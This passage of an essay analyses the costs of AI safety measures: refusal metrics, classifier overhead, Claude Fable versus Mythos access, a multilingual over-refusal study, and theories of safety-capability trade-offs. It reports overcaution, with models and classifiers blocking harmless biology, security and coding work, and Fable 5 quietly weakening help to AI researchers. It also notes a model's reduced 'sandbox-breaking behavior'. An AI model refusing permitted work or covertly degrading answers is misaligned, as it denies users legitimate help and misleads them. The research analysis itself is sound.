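where a dual-use request is one that could serve either a good purpose or a harmful one. Suppose one model refuses 90% of the dual-use requests and 60% of the benign ones, while another refuses 50% and 5%. The more cautious model has a J of 0.30 and the other has 0.45, so the model that refuses less is better at telling the requests apart. A model that refuses everything gets zero, as does one that refuses nothing. (The measure treats every dual-use refusal as correct, which a vaccine researcher might dispute.)

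### What a filter costs

Developers train models to refuse, and they also run classifiers. These are separate, usually smaller AI systems that read the user's request, the model's answer or both, and intervene if they detect something dangerous. A classifier doesn't change the main model's abilities, but it uses computing power and sometimes blocks harmless requests.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025), a paper from Anthropic, reports that the company's classifiers raised refusals in real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about one extra refusal per 260 requests, and added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. In Leike's terms, the added computation is a 23.7% tax on every answer, including answers to harmless questions about cooking.

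A later version, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), reduced both the extra computation and the refusals. It screens every exchange with a classifier that uses very little computation and sends only suspicious exchanges to a more demanding one. Suppose the second check uses half as much computation as the answer itself, the first uses 0.5% as much, and 2% of exchanges look suspicious. The average extra computation is then 0.5% + 2% × 50% = 1.5%, instead of the 50% needed to run the second check on everything. Anthropic reported a fortyfold reduction in computation compared with running its full classifier on everything, and a refusal rate of 0.05% of traffic, or one request in 2,000, so most of the earlier overhead was avoidable.

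These figures come from classifiers that covered a narrow range of subjects. The new classifiers Anthropic released with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 covered cybersecurity and most of biology and chemistry, and they triggered in just under 5% of sessions. A session can contain many requests, so this isn't directly comparable with 0.05% of traffic, but the number of people affected depends on a classifier's coverage as well as its accuracy.

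### One model, two levels of access

Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5, with some of the safeguards lifted. Anthropic at first offered Mythos only to a small group of organisations that defend software and infrastructure. When a classifier stops a request to Fable, the user usually gets an answer from an older and less capable model in Anthropic's Opus series, which is a smaller loss than a flat refusal. Anthropic says Fable performs effectively as well as Mythos in the 95% of sessions where no request is stopped.

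Classifiers that trigger in under 5% of sessions on average can still affect some users far more than others. Suppose 20 of 1,000 users are biologists, and the classifiers trigger in 90% of their sessions and 1% of everyone else's. If all users have the same number of sessions, the overall rate is only 2.8%, yet the biologists can hardly use the model for their work.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. The alternative was to hold the model back from everyone for weeks or months while the company built a more precise classifier. In effect, Anthropic chose to restrict biologists' use of the model rather than delay access for all its customers.

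Two months later, a retrained classifier reduced these biology fallbacks by about 85%. Patients could ask about lab results and students about cells, but requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

Security researchers had similar complaints. *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité*, an article on a French technology site, reports that Fable 5 blocked even simple jobs such as analysing code. The blogger paddo (2026) writes in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because the cybersecurity safeguards intervened on unrelated tasks. The two models share the same weights, so this measures a performance tax much more cleanly than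 most comparisons between an aligned model and an unaligned one.

The current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out in November 2026. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early tests. Blocks fell by about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones, which would mean that more than half of the earlier blocks did not improve safety.

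Fable now scores nearly as well as Mythos on a test of scientific work at the command line (74.6% versus 75.3%), according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. For cybersecurity and protein design, the company gives scores only for Mythos, so its table doesn't show how much a Fable user loses in the fields where the safeguards matter most. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, while Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off found 81.3%, or about 150 fewer, which gives a rough idea of the loss in cybersecurity. But Fable sends blocked security questions to Opus 4.8, an older model that probably does worse.

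Professionals can avoid much of this loss by proving who they are. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for Mythos. Large customers can also use Mythos to scan their own code without joining the verification programme. People without an institution, such as students or volunteers who maintain free software, are the most likely to be left out.

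Fortune (2026) reported in June that Fable 5 limited its help to AI researchers developing frontier language models without telling them. Anthropic estimated that this affected about 0.03% of traffic. It later apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and decided to make the limits visible, while warning that users might see more false alarms for a time. Hidden limits can do more harm than the irritation of a visible refusal, because a researcher who doesn't know that an answer was deliberately weakened may draw wrong conclusions from it.

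Safety measures can also reduce privacy. Anthropic keeps Fable users' data for 30 days by default to detect misuse that unfolds over many requests. This is awkward for a hospital or law firm that has promised clients not to leave copies of their files with other companies. Anthropic is building a system that would keep the data on the customer's own computers. Until it is ready, eligible customers can opt out of retention.

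### Waiting for safer models

Anthropic chose delay over refusals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

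Both are time-to-deployment taxes in Leike's sense. Anthropic may lose customers to rivals, and everybody who would have benefited from the new model has to wait for it.

The training delay will probably slow overall AI progress by much less than six weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated, in a response published in December, that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 6% of the minimum delay. One likely reason is that Anthropic continues its smaller-scale research in the meantime, so it can start the postponed run with better methods.

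The delay still has a point, because its main purpose is to give Anthropic's staff time to work on security and alignment. But it is hard to put a value on time. A customer waiting for the model may lose six weeks, while someone who wants society to have longer to prepare gains only a few days.

### Does safety cost more in some languages?

Yoon and colleagues tested whether safety training makes a model less helpful in some languages than in others. They took 100 English prompts each from XSTest, OR-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to translate them into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. Including the English originals, this produced 1,800 prompts, all harmless but likely to trigger a cautious response.

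Four open models, and a copy of each with refusal disabled, answered every prompt. GPT-5-mini then judged which answer in each pair was more helpful. It judged every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, because AI judges can favour whichever answer comes first. The "safety cost" is roughly the percentage of comparisons won by the copy with refusal disabled, so 50% means the two are equally helpful. The table gives averages over the three sets of prompts.

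| Language | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen2.5 72B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 17.5 | 28.4 | 50.1 | 57.4 |
| Chinese | 33.6 | 34.0 | 44.1 | 55.6 |
| Vietnamese | 37.6 | 40.0 | 51.9 | 47.0 |
| Arabic | 36.9 | 41.4 | 54.7 | 44.1 |
| Korean | 37.6 | 40.6 | 53.9 | 43.8 |
| Thai | 38.6 | 40.9 | 48.9 | 45.0 |

With Gemma 3, the Safety Cost averaged 19.3 points higher in the other five languages than in English, and with Qwen2.5 it was 10.9 points higher. There was almost no difference with Llama 3.3, and with Qwen3 the cost was 10.3 points lower outside English. The results for only two of the four models support Yoon and colleagues' claim that non-English users "consistently bear a higher Safety Cost".

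Most of the figures are also below 50%, so the judge usually preferred the aligned model, even in Korean or Thai. This is more likely because disabling refusal damaged the copies than because safety training made the answers more helpful. For example, disabling refusal lowered Gemma's average on a set of ordinary multilingual tests from 66.0 to 62.2. Comparing the aligned model with a damaged copy understates how much safety training reduces helpfulness, so the table is a poor guide to the total loss.

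The differences between languages are more reliable, as long as the damage was similar in each. For Gemma, the damage was slightly worse outside English, so the measurements would understate the extra burden there.

Refusals explain part of the difference. On OR-Bench-Hard, Gemma refused 22% of the prompts in English and 53% in Vietnamese, while the altered copy refused none in either language. But on XSTest, Gemma refused slightly less often in Korean than in English (11% and 15%), and the cost was much higher in Korean (38% and 21%). The answers Gemma gave in Korean compared less well with the altered copy's than its English answers did.

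Losses of this kind are hard to see in any one answer. One prompt asks how to check that security cameras work. The aligned Qwen2.5 gives ten sensible steps, and the altered copy gives fourteen, including testing how the camera pans and zooms. The judge slightly preferred the longer list, but nobody could tell from this pair alone whether safety training contributed to the difference. Only the pattern over hundreds of pairs is informative, and some of that pattern reflects answer length. When Yoon and colleagues compared only answers of similar length, the gap between English and the other languages shrank from 19.3 to 13.3 points for Gemma and from 10.9 to 8.0 for Qwen2.5.

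They also gave the models 300 ordinary requests that should not trigger any caution. On these, the gap disappeared for Qwen2.5, which suggests that it comes from how the model handles sensitive questions. For Gemma, a gap of 6.2 points remained, so perhaps a third of the original difference has some other cause.

### The "double penalty"

Yoon and colleagues also argue that many non-English speakers get both less helpful answers and weaker protection from harmful ones. They measure protection by how much safety training reduces the rate of harmful answers on a separate set of dangerous prompts.

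For Gemma, protection barely differs between languages. Safety training reduced harmful answers by 78.4 percentage points in English and by 76.2 to 79.1 points in the other languages. The measure can also mislead. With Qwen2.5, Thai speakers count as less protected than English speakers even though they saw fewer harmful answers. The aligned model gave harmful answers to 3.2% of the dangerous prompts in Thai, about half its rate in English, but its unaligned copy was also less harmful in Thai, so the reduction was smaller.

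Llama 3.3 is the clearest case of weaker protection. It gave harmful answers to 7.9% of the prompts in English, 15.2% in Arabic and 16.2% in Vietnamese. Its safety cost was also higher than in English, but only by 4.6 points in Arabic and 1.8 in Vietnamese, which could well be chance with 300 prompts. Large extra costs and much weaker protection in particular languages therefore mostly occur in different models.

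Yoon and colleagues say Qwen3's cost is low outside English because its safety training often fails to take effect there. This fits the Korean results, where Qwen3 gave harmful answers to 10.2% of the dangerous prompts, compared with 6.7% in English. It fits the Thai results less well, since the rate of harmful answers was the same as in English but the cost was 12 points lower.

### How far to trust the judge and the translations

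An AI judge may be biased, so Yoon and colleagues asked one native speaker each of English, Korean and Chinese to judge about 100 pairs. When the person and the AI judge both picked a winner, they picked the same one 88 to 93% of the time. Nobody did this check for Arabic, Thai or Vietnamese. A stronger AI judge, GPT-5.2, also found a gap, though a slightly smaller one.

The judge is also instructed to prefer whichever answer gives more of what the user asked for and not to reward refusals or moralising. That is reasonable for harmless questions, but it means a useful warning may count for little.

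Native speakers gave the Korean and Chinese translations an average of about 4.8 out of 5 for preserving the meaning. But a quarter of the XSTest prompts depend on a word with two meanings, and another quarter on a figure of speech. In English, "kill" can mean *murder* or *stop a program*, but another language may use different words for the two, so the translated prompt may sound more or less alarming than the original. Translated American questions also may not represent what Korean speakers actually ask.

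### Other groups of users

Over-refusal can also depend on whom a request is about. Kyuri Im, Shuzhou Yuan and Michael Färber (2026) studied requests to rewrite hateful text so that it is no longer hateful. Yoon and colleagues cite this study as evidence that models refuse some harmless requests because the requests mention particular nationalities, religions or minorities. A moderator cleaning up abuse aimed at one of these groups may therefore get less help than one dealing with other abuse.

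In an earlier study, Khaoula Chehbouni and colleagues (2024) asked Meta's Llama 2 harmless questions that mentioned different demographic groups, and found that the trade-off between safety and helpfulness was greater for some groups than for others.

The effect may be shrinking. In *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), Flor Miriam Plaza-del Arco and colleagues told 16 models to answer as people of various backgrounds and counted the false refusals. Some backgrounds led to more false refusals in some models, but the effect was weaker in more capable models, and the choice of model and task also strongly affected the results. They concluded that earlier work had probably overestimated the effect of the persona.

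### Why these groups pay more

Under differential privacy, results for small groups lose accuracy because a fixed amount of protection is large compared with the data those groups provide. Nobody can remove that loss while protecting everyone equally.

No comparable constraint forces a model to be less helpful in Korean. A question about stopping a computer program is as harmless in Korean as in English, and speakers of different languages don't have to share a fixed budget of safety. The more likely cause is that developers have less safety data in some languages, or have checked its effects less carefully. Yoon and colleagues take this view, and describe much of the lost helpfulness as "collateral damage" from training methods designed mainly around English.

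Llama 3.3 offers some support for the idea that more attention to a language may improve both safety and helpfulness. Of the five languages other than English, it officially supports only Thai. Its rate of harmful answers in Thai was 8.9%, close to the English rate and lower than in any of the other four languages. Its safety cost was also slightly lower in Thai than in English. However, one language in one model isn't much evidence.

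Results from the two models that Yoon and colleagues trained themselves also suggest that the cost depends on the data. Their safety examples were all in English, and the cost was about 16 points higher in English than the average for the other languages they tested, so English speakers are not always the least affected. Nobody has yet shown that better-balanced safety data would close the gap in a model like Gemma. Training two copies that differ only in that respect would test this directly.

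A language with few speakers online somewhat resembles a small population in differential privacy, since it also provides less data, in this case for safety training. But a developer can pay people to write more examples in Thai, whereas the Census Bureau can't add residents to a village.

The professions are a harder case. Some of what biologists and security researchers lost was avoidable, because Anthropic later removed many of the blocks while, by its own account, keeping the safeguards as strong. But if a vaccine researcher and someone planning a biological attack send exactly the same request, a classifier that takes only the text as input must treat them alike. However well it is trained, it can't stop the attacker without also stopping the researcher. To answer the researcher, the developer must either accept the risk of helping the attacker or find out more about who is asking. Verification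 provides that information, but it requires paperwork and some loss of privacy, and it helps only people who can prove that their work is legitimate.

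## Does the way models represent safety force a loss of capability?

Test scores and refusal rates can't establish a minimum alignment tax, so some researchers have looked for one in the mathematics of a language model's internal workings. Robin Young derives a trade-off from the angle between two directions in a model's internal space, and Yotam Wolf and colleagues derive one from the noise that a correction adds to unrelated answers.

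### Traits as directions

When a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. In a model with a width of 4,096, the list has 4,096 numbers, and we can treat it as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. According to the linear representation hypothesis, traits correspond to directions in this space. Moving the point in one direction makes the model more likely to refuse, and moving it in another might make its answer more formal.

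There is good evidence for this in the case of refusal. Andy Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that a single direction largely controls whether a model refuses. Similarly, *Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports that different training examples of refusal push a model's weights in almost the same few directions, so one example has nearly the same effect as a large set.

The model may also use those directions for things other than safety. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) identified the directions in which alignment had most changed the weights of five Llama and Qwen models. They then trained the aligned models further, on mathematics problems or on harmful answers, and kept only the part of each change that lay along those directions. For both kinds of training, this part had more effect than the part along random directions. When the training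 data was 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers, removing the same directions reduced both harmfulness and mathematical skill. If safety shares its directions with useful skills, changing one may well disturb the other.

### Young's frontier

*What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) calculates how large that disturbance has to be. Let v be the safety direction and c the direction in which some capability score rises fastest, both with length 1. Alignment shifts the model's activations by δ. The safety gain ΔS is v·δ, the length of the shift measured along v, and the capability change ΔC is c·δ. The shift can be no longer than B, because training on human feedback usually includes a penalty for moving far from the original model.

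To find the largest safety gain for a given ΔC, split the shift into a part along c and a part perpendicular to it. The first part has length ΔC, so by Pythagoras's theorem the second can be at most √(B² − ΔC²) long. If the angle between v and c is α, the safety direction also has two parts, cos α along c and sin α perpendicular to it. The best shift points its perpendicular part the same way as the perpendicular part of v, which gives

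ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²).

Suppose B = 1 and the developer wants no change in capability. The formula then reduces to ΔS = sin α. The safety gain is 0.985 at 80°, 0.866 at 60° and 0.174 at 10°, compared with 1 if the developer ignored capability. Holding capability fixed therefore costs very little when the directions are nearly perpendicular, and most of the safety gain when they nearly coincide. (OGPSA, the training method that subtracts overlapping gradients, relies on the same geometry.)

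Young defines the tax rate τ as the squared length of the part of v that lies in the space spanned by the capability directions. For a single capability, τ is cos² α, where α is the angle between v and the capability direction. That gives 0.03 at 80°, 0.25 at 60° and 0.97 at 10°. The largest safety gain that leaves every capability unchanged is B√(1 − τ).

Small overlaps can add up. If ten capability directions are perpendicular to one another and each has a cosine of 0.3 with the safety direction, τ is 10 × 0.09 = 0.9. Protecting one of these capabilities would leave 95% of the possible safety gain, but protecting all ten would leave only 32%. When capability directions overlap with one another, the shared part counts only once, so τ can be lower than the sum.

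### A tax or a benefit?

At α = 0 the formula becomes ΔS = ΔC, so safety and capability rise together. The formula therefore doesn't support Young's description of the trade-off at 0° as linear and unavoidable, or the claim that any safety gain requires a loss of capability when τ = 1. The table shows the results at other angles when B = 1.

| Angle | Tax rate τ | Safety gain with capability unchanged | Capability change at the maximum safety gain |
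|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| 60° | 0.25 | 0.866 | +0.5 |
| 90° | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 120° | 0.25 | 0.866 | −0.5 |
| 180° | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Squaring the cosine removes its sign, so the tax rate τ is the same at 60°, where the safest shift improves capability, and at 120°, where it reduces capability. A high τ means that safety can't change much without capability rising or falling too, but capability falls only if the angle is above 90°. Young proves that a "negative tax" is possible, in which improving a capability also improves safety, but τ can't distinguish that case from a real conflict.

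Young's examples make more sense with the sign restored. Persuasive and manipulative writing may depend on the same skills, such as guessing what a reader believes. If so, a shift that makes a model less manipulative also makes it less persuasive, and the angle between safety and persuasion is close to 180°.

Even at angles above 90°, safety can improve somewhat without reducing capability. At 120°, safety can rise by up to 0.866 with no loss of capability. A gain of 0.95 lowers capability by 0.20, and the full gain of 1 lowers it by 0.50, so most of the loss comes from the last 5% of the safety gain. Raising B from 1 to 1.155 would allow a gain of 1 with no loss. The developer sets B by choosing the penalty, although the formula becomes less reliable for larger shifts.

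Below 90°, the developer may still give up some potential gain in capability. At 60°, the safest shift raises capability by 0.5, while a rival who ignored safety could raise it by 1 under the same limit. This is a disadvantage in a competitive market, but it comes from the limit on the size of the shift, and the aligned model is still more capable than it was before.

Conflicts do occur in practice. *NeuronGuard* (2026) reports that the gradients for safety and for a user's task were more than 90° apart in a large fraction of training steps. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because two random directions are more than 90° apart half the time.

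Other evidence points the other way. Amin (2026), in *Lying Is Just a Phase*, compared how 40 models represent reasoning and truthfulness within their attention heads, the parts of a network that bring in information from earlier words. The median cosine between the two was +0.52. Young's formula squares the cosine, so it would give a tax rate of 0.27 for either +0.52 or −0.52. Amin also found that better reasoning scores went with lower truthfulness scores among small models and with higher ones among large models. These correlations are across models, so they don't measure an angle inside any one model, but a squared measure would miss a reversal like that.

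A similar problem affects Young's result about two safety goals, such as harmlessness and helpfulness. Young proves that holding a capability fixed "strictly improves" the trade-off between the goals if the capability helps one and hurts the other. Suppose the two goals are perpendicular and have cosines of +0.5 and −0.5 with a reasoning skill. With B = 1, the largest equal gain the developer can make on both goals is 0.707, whether or not reasoning has to stay fixed. Fixing it only lowers the developer's largest possible gain on either goal alone, from 1 to 0.866. The trade-off appears to improve because Young measures each gain as a share of that lower maximum. An extra constraint can't increase the absolute gains that are possible.

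### Does the tax shrink in wider models?

A model has to represent far more features than it has dimensions, so it can't make all the unrelated ones perpendicular. Young assumes that the features point in more or less random directions. The squares of a unit vector's coordinates add up to 1, so in d dimensions the average square is 1/d. The squared cosine between two random directions is therefore 1/d on average, and m′ skills unrelated to safety add about m′/d to the tax rate.

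With 50 unrelated skills and a width of 4,096, the ratio of skills to width is about 0.012. At that ratio, the safety gain available without losing capability is only 0.6% lower. Quadrupling the width reduces the ratio to 0.003, but the ratio stays the same if the number of skills also quadruples.

The rest of the tax rate, τ₀, comes from skills that overlap with safety because of what the tasks have in common. If two such skills have cosines of 0.3 and 0.4 with safety at every model width, τ₀ is 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25. Quadrupling the width then lowers the total tax rate only from 0.262 to 0.253.

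Researchers could test this by measuring the tax rate for each task in models of several widths. If the rate falls as width increases, the overlap is incidental and larger models will mostly remove it. If it levels off above zero, Young concludes that the trade-off is fundamental.

The test would be difficult to carry out because a single unrelated skill should have a tax rate of only about 0.0002 at a width of 4,096, or an angle of 89°. Errors in estimating the directions could easily be much larger than that. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) describes an early analysis that estimated a safety direction from only eight pairs of prompts and found cosines of 0.14 to 0.45 with a direction for politically sensitive topics. In Young's terms, those cosines would have implied a tax rate of 0.02 to 0.20, but the apparent overlap did not hold up with 120 pairs. The paper recommends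 at least 60 to 90 pairs.

Two directions can be related even when the cosine between them is tiny. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) found cosines of about 0.006 in the space of all a model's weights even where there were significant correlations, because almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular in a space with billions of dimensions.

A tax rate might also level off because of how the models were trained. Models in the same family usually share much of their training data and method, and a weakness in either could keep two directions close together at every width. To show that the task itself causes this overlap, researchers would need to find it in models trained very differently.

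In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) looked for studies that directly measure how the burden of alignment changes with model size and found none. The closest studies mostly compare two to five sizes or mix different model families. Canale's pilot on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters found that the computation needed to correct false answers hardly changed with size. Its results for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) were inconclusive. The pilot measured how much computation correction takes, so it does not directly test Young's prediction about lost capability.

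### What an angle leaves out

Young reports no experiments. The nearest thing to a test is the work of Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, who tried to predict before safety training which parts of a model would lose the most capability. For each attention head, they calculated

conflict = (1 − cos α) / 2,

where α is the angle between the gradients for safety and for general knowledge. This keeps the sign. The result is 0 if the gradients agree, 0.5 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they are opposed. They then switched off each head in turn to see how much the model's knowledge and its refusals depended on it, and combined the two measures into one score.

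To check the score, they trained only a quarter of the heads at a time. In Qwen2.5 7B, training the lowest-scoring quarter reduced average capability from 76.9 to 73.3, while training the highest-scoring quarter reduced it to 54.8. Safety rose from 57.3 to 81.5 in the first case and to 77.3 in the second. The difference in capability was smaller in Llama 3.1 8B, where it fell from 66.1 to 61.3 with the lowest-scoring quarter and to 56.0 with the highest. Across the three models tested, the correlation between the score and the capability lost per point of safety gained was between 0.73 and 0.95. Each correlation is based on only four groups of heads, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the choice of heads clearly affected how much capability was lost.

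The angle didn't predict the loss well without the measure of how much the model depended on each head. This is a problem for Young's tax rate, which uses only angles. Young gives every capability direction a length of 1, which discards how strongly the capability responds to a shift. Two tasks can both be at 120° to safety, yet the same shift might lower the score on one by a tenth of a point and on the other by ten points.

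Young's frontier also assumes that alignment shifts the model's activations by the same average amount on every input. A model could instead learn a shift that occurs only when it reads a harmful request. Its answers to mathematics problems would then stay the same even if the safety and mathematics directions were exactly opposed. Safety training is rarely this selective, as the losses on reasoning tests show, but the geometry allows it. Young suggests that the predicted trade-off is a lower bound on the difficulty if models represent traits in more complicated ways than the theory assumes. A shift that depends on the input is one of those ways, but it could make the trade-off easier.

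Young acknowledges several other limits. The formula is accurate only for small shifts, since the directions may rotate as the model changes. It describes average behaviour, and Young expects protection against deliberate attacks to reduce capability more. It also assumes that the safety direction, v, does represent safety, so a developer could move a model a long way along v without losing capability and find that v captured only the habit of sounding cautious.

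### Why small corrections are cheap

In Young's linear formula, a shift perpendicular to a capability does not harm it. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, explain why such a shift may still do a little harm. They study steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's activations as it answers, without changing its weights. They calculate the vector as the main direction in which activations differ between the texts in 128 contrasting pairs, such as a refusal and a compliant answer to the same harmful request.

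A model scores every candidate for its next word, and a word's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score. Suppose a model gives an aligned answer to a harmful request 25% of the time, so the odds are 1:3. Steering raises the scores of aligned answers relative to the others by an amount proportional to its strength, so each extra unit of strength multiplies the odds by at least a fixed factor. If that factor is 2, the odds rise to 2:3, 4:3 and 8:3, and the share of aligned answers rises to 40%, 57% and 73%. The rise is almost linear until it flattens near 100%. The proof assumes that the steering vector cleanly separates aligned answers from misaligned ones.

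For an unrelated question, such as one about medical genetics, Wolf and colleagues assume that steering changes the scores of the likely answers at random. Suppose that the right answer has a probability of 80% and two wrong ones have 10% each, and that steering raises one wrong answer's score by x relative to the right one and lowers the other's by x. The probability of the right answer becomes

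0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1eˣ + 0.1e⁻ˣ).

For small x, the increase in one wrong answer almost cancels the decrease in the other. The increase is slightly larger because the exponential curve rises faster than it falls, and the difference grows with x². The right answer loses 0.08 percentage points at x = 0.1, 0.32 at x = 0.2 and 1.28 at x = 0.4, so doubling the strength quadruples the loss.

Small corrections therefore reduce helpfulness only slightly. Halving the strength of steering halves the gain in alignment but cuts the loss of helpfulness to a quarter. Very strong steering overrides what the model has learned, and its accuracy on a four-option test falls towards the 25% expected from guessing.

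Wolf and colleagues tested this on two models without alignment training, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B. They steered the models towards refusing harmful requests and disagreeing with racist statements. In Llama 2, a steering strength of 2.5 was enough to make aligned responses more common than misaligned ones. They then asked the steered models MMLU questions on international law, medical genetics and computer science. The probability of the right answer was highest near zero steering and fell slowly at first, roughly as predicted. They judged the loss at 2.5 to be modest.

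The theory predicted the shapes of the curves better than their steepness. Across all the experiments on Llama 2, the constant that sets how fast alignment rises was 0.5 to 3 when Wolf and colleagues fitted it to the model's behaviour, but only 0.1 to 0.4 when they estimated it from the activations. The straight rise on harmful requests is also partly a result of averaging. The model always gave its most probable answer, so each request switched from compliance to refusal at a single strength, and those strengths were spread fairly evenly over 100 requests.

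The proof also gives only a ceiling on helpfulness, which starts above the model's actual performance, so it doesn't show that a small correction must reduce helpfulness. With one of the settings Wolf and colleagues use to illustrate the ceiling, a model that is right 80% of the time has a ceiling of 94% before any steering. Mild steering could raise helpfulness without contradicting the theorem, which guarantees a loss only once the steering is strong enough to bring the ceiling below 80%.

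### Limits on one model

Both results describe changes to an already trained model. Wolf and colleagues' result is narrower still, because it applies only when steering adds random noise to unrelated answers. They point out that fine-tuning needn't add such noise, because it makes a large change in many small steps and can adjust to several goals along the way.

Young's angle is a property of a particular network, so a developer who trains a new model on different data may get a different angle and a different frontier. The lower bounds for differential privacy cover every possible algorithm because they follow from the definition of privacy alone. A comparable result from Young's geometry would require a proof that every sufficiently capable model has a safety direction more than 90° from some capability direction, and that no shift confined to harmful requests can avoid the loss.

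Young argues that some overlap comes from the task itself. A chemist and a poisoner need much the same knowledge of which reactions are dangerous, so removing it from a model to hinder the poisoner also makes the model less useful to the chemist. But alignment doesn't always require a model to lack dangerous knowledge. If the model can know the chemistry and reliably decline to help a poisoner, the overlap needn't make it less useful to the chemist.

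## Do impossibility theorems about alignment prove that safety has a price?

A chemist and a poisoner want some of the same facts, whichever network they ask. To prove that this overlap makes every possible system less useful, researchers need a definition of safety that doesn't refer to a particular network. They have proposed several and proved theorems about them. None of the theorems shows that an aligned system must always be less capable than an unaligned one, but one describes a real conflict over knowledge that has both good and harmful uses.

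The theorems are fairly new. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a research agenda, called trade-offs between safety and performance "poorly understood" and asked for a precise account of them. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language model theory, still listed the mathematical limits of safety guarantees among the open challenges.

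The lower bounds for differential privacy suggest four questions to ask about any theorem of this kind:

- Does it define safety exactly?
- Does it define usefulness exactly?
- Does its limit apply to every possible system?
- Does a known method come close to the limit?

### Limiting what an attacker can learn

*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) proposes the definition closest to differential privacy. The definition limits how much someone who wants to do harm can learn from a model's answers.

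Suppose a question has four possible answers and it would be dangerous for an attacker to know the right one. An attacker who can only guess gives the right answer a 25% chance. If talking to the model raises this to 50%, the leakage is

0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.25) = 0.5 bits.

In general, the number of bits leaked is p × log₂(p/p₀), where p₀ is the attacker's confidence in the forbidden answer before and p is the confidence after. The factor p gives more weight to knowledge an attacker could act on. Raising the attacker's confidence from 10% to 90% leaks 2.9 bits, while raising it from 0.1% to 0.9% leaks only 0.03, although both are ninefold increases.

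A system satisfies the definition if its average leakage is at most ε bits, whatever questions the attacker asks and whatever beliefs the attacker starts with, within a specified range. This ε is a number of bits, unlike the ε of differential privacy. Leaks add up much as privacy losses do. If k answers are related to one another only through what the attacker wants to know, and each answer leaks at most ε bits, then together they leak at most kε bits.

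Glukhov and colleagues borrow randomised response from the privacy literature to show how a developer could meet this standard. The system gives the model's real answer with probability t and an empty answer otherwise, where t is ε divided by the most that any real answer could leak. If the worst answer would leak 2 bits and ε is 0.1, the system answers 5% of questions and is 5% as useful as before. If the limit of 0.1 bits covers 20 questions, the system can answer only 0.25% of them.

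Most of that loss is avoidable, as was most of the error when the clinic used randomised response. The system refuses 95% of questions about cooking because t depends on the most dangerous question anyone could ask. A developer who could estimate how much each question leaks could set a separate t for each. The system would then always answer the questions that leak nothing, and it would still satisfy the definition.

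Glukhov and colleagues also prove a limit that covers every way of restricting answers. They measure usefulness as the number of bits that an answer teaches a harmless user about whatever that user wants to know. The limit is

usefulness ≤ ε + R + P.

R is how much uncertainty about the user's question would remain for someone who knew the answer to the attacker's question. P is how much someone can learn from the model's answer about the permitted answers to the attacker's question.

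The attacker's question is irrelevant to someone who wants to bake bread, so R equals all of this user's uncertainty. The user can't learn more than that, so the theorem allows a perfectly useful answer. A vaccine researcher, however, may want to know exactly what the attacker wants to know. R is then zero, and if P is also zero, the researcher can learn at most ε bits.

In an intermediate case, the researcher's question has eight equally likely answers, which is 3 bits of uncertainty, and the forbidden fact would narrow them down to two. R is then 1 bit. With P at zero and ε at 0.1, the researcher can learn at most 1.1 of the 3 bits.

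The proof divides what the user learns into what is relevant to the attacker's question and what isn't. The relevant part is at most ε plus P, by the definition of safety, and the rest is at most R, the uncertainty that remains once the attacker's question is answered.

The conflict is real because a lot of knowledge is dual-use. Answers that are harmless on their own can be dangerous in combination, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also notes. A limit on what attackers can learn therefore has to count some answers that look innocent, not only the openly dangerous ones.

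The theorem assumes that the system treats the attacker and the researcher alike, so a developer who verifies users can avoid the loss.

The definition is also harder to apply than differential privacy, which assumes nothing about what an attacker knows. Here the developer needs a list of forbidden answers and a range of beliefs that attackers might start with. The model leaks nothing by repeating a textbook fact that every attacker already knows. If the developer wrongly assumes that attackers don't know it, researchers lose a useful answer with no gain in safety.

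The standard is also weaker in one respect. It limits only the average leakage, so a system can give a complete forbidden answer 5% of the time and still meet it. Dwork and colleagues rejected this kind of random full disclosure for privacy.

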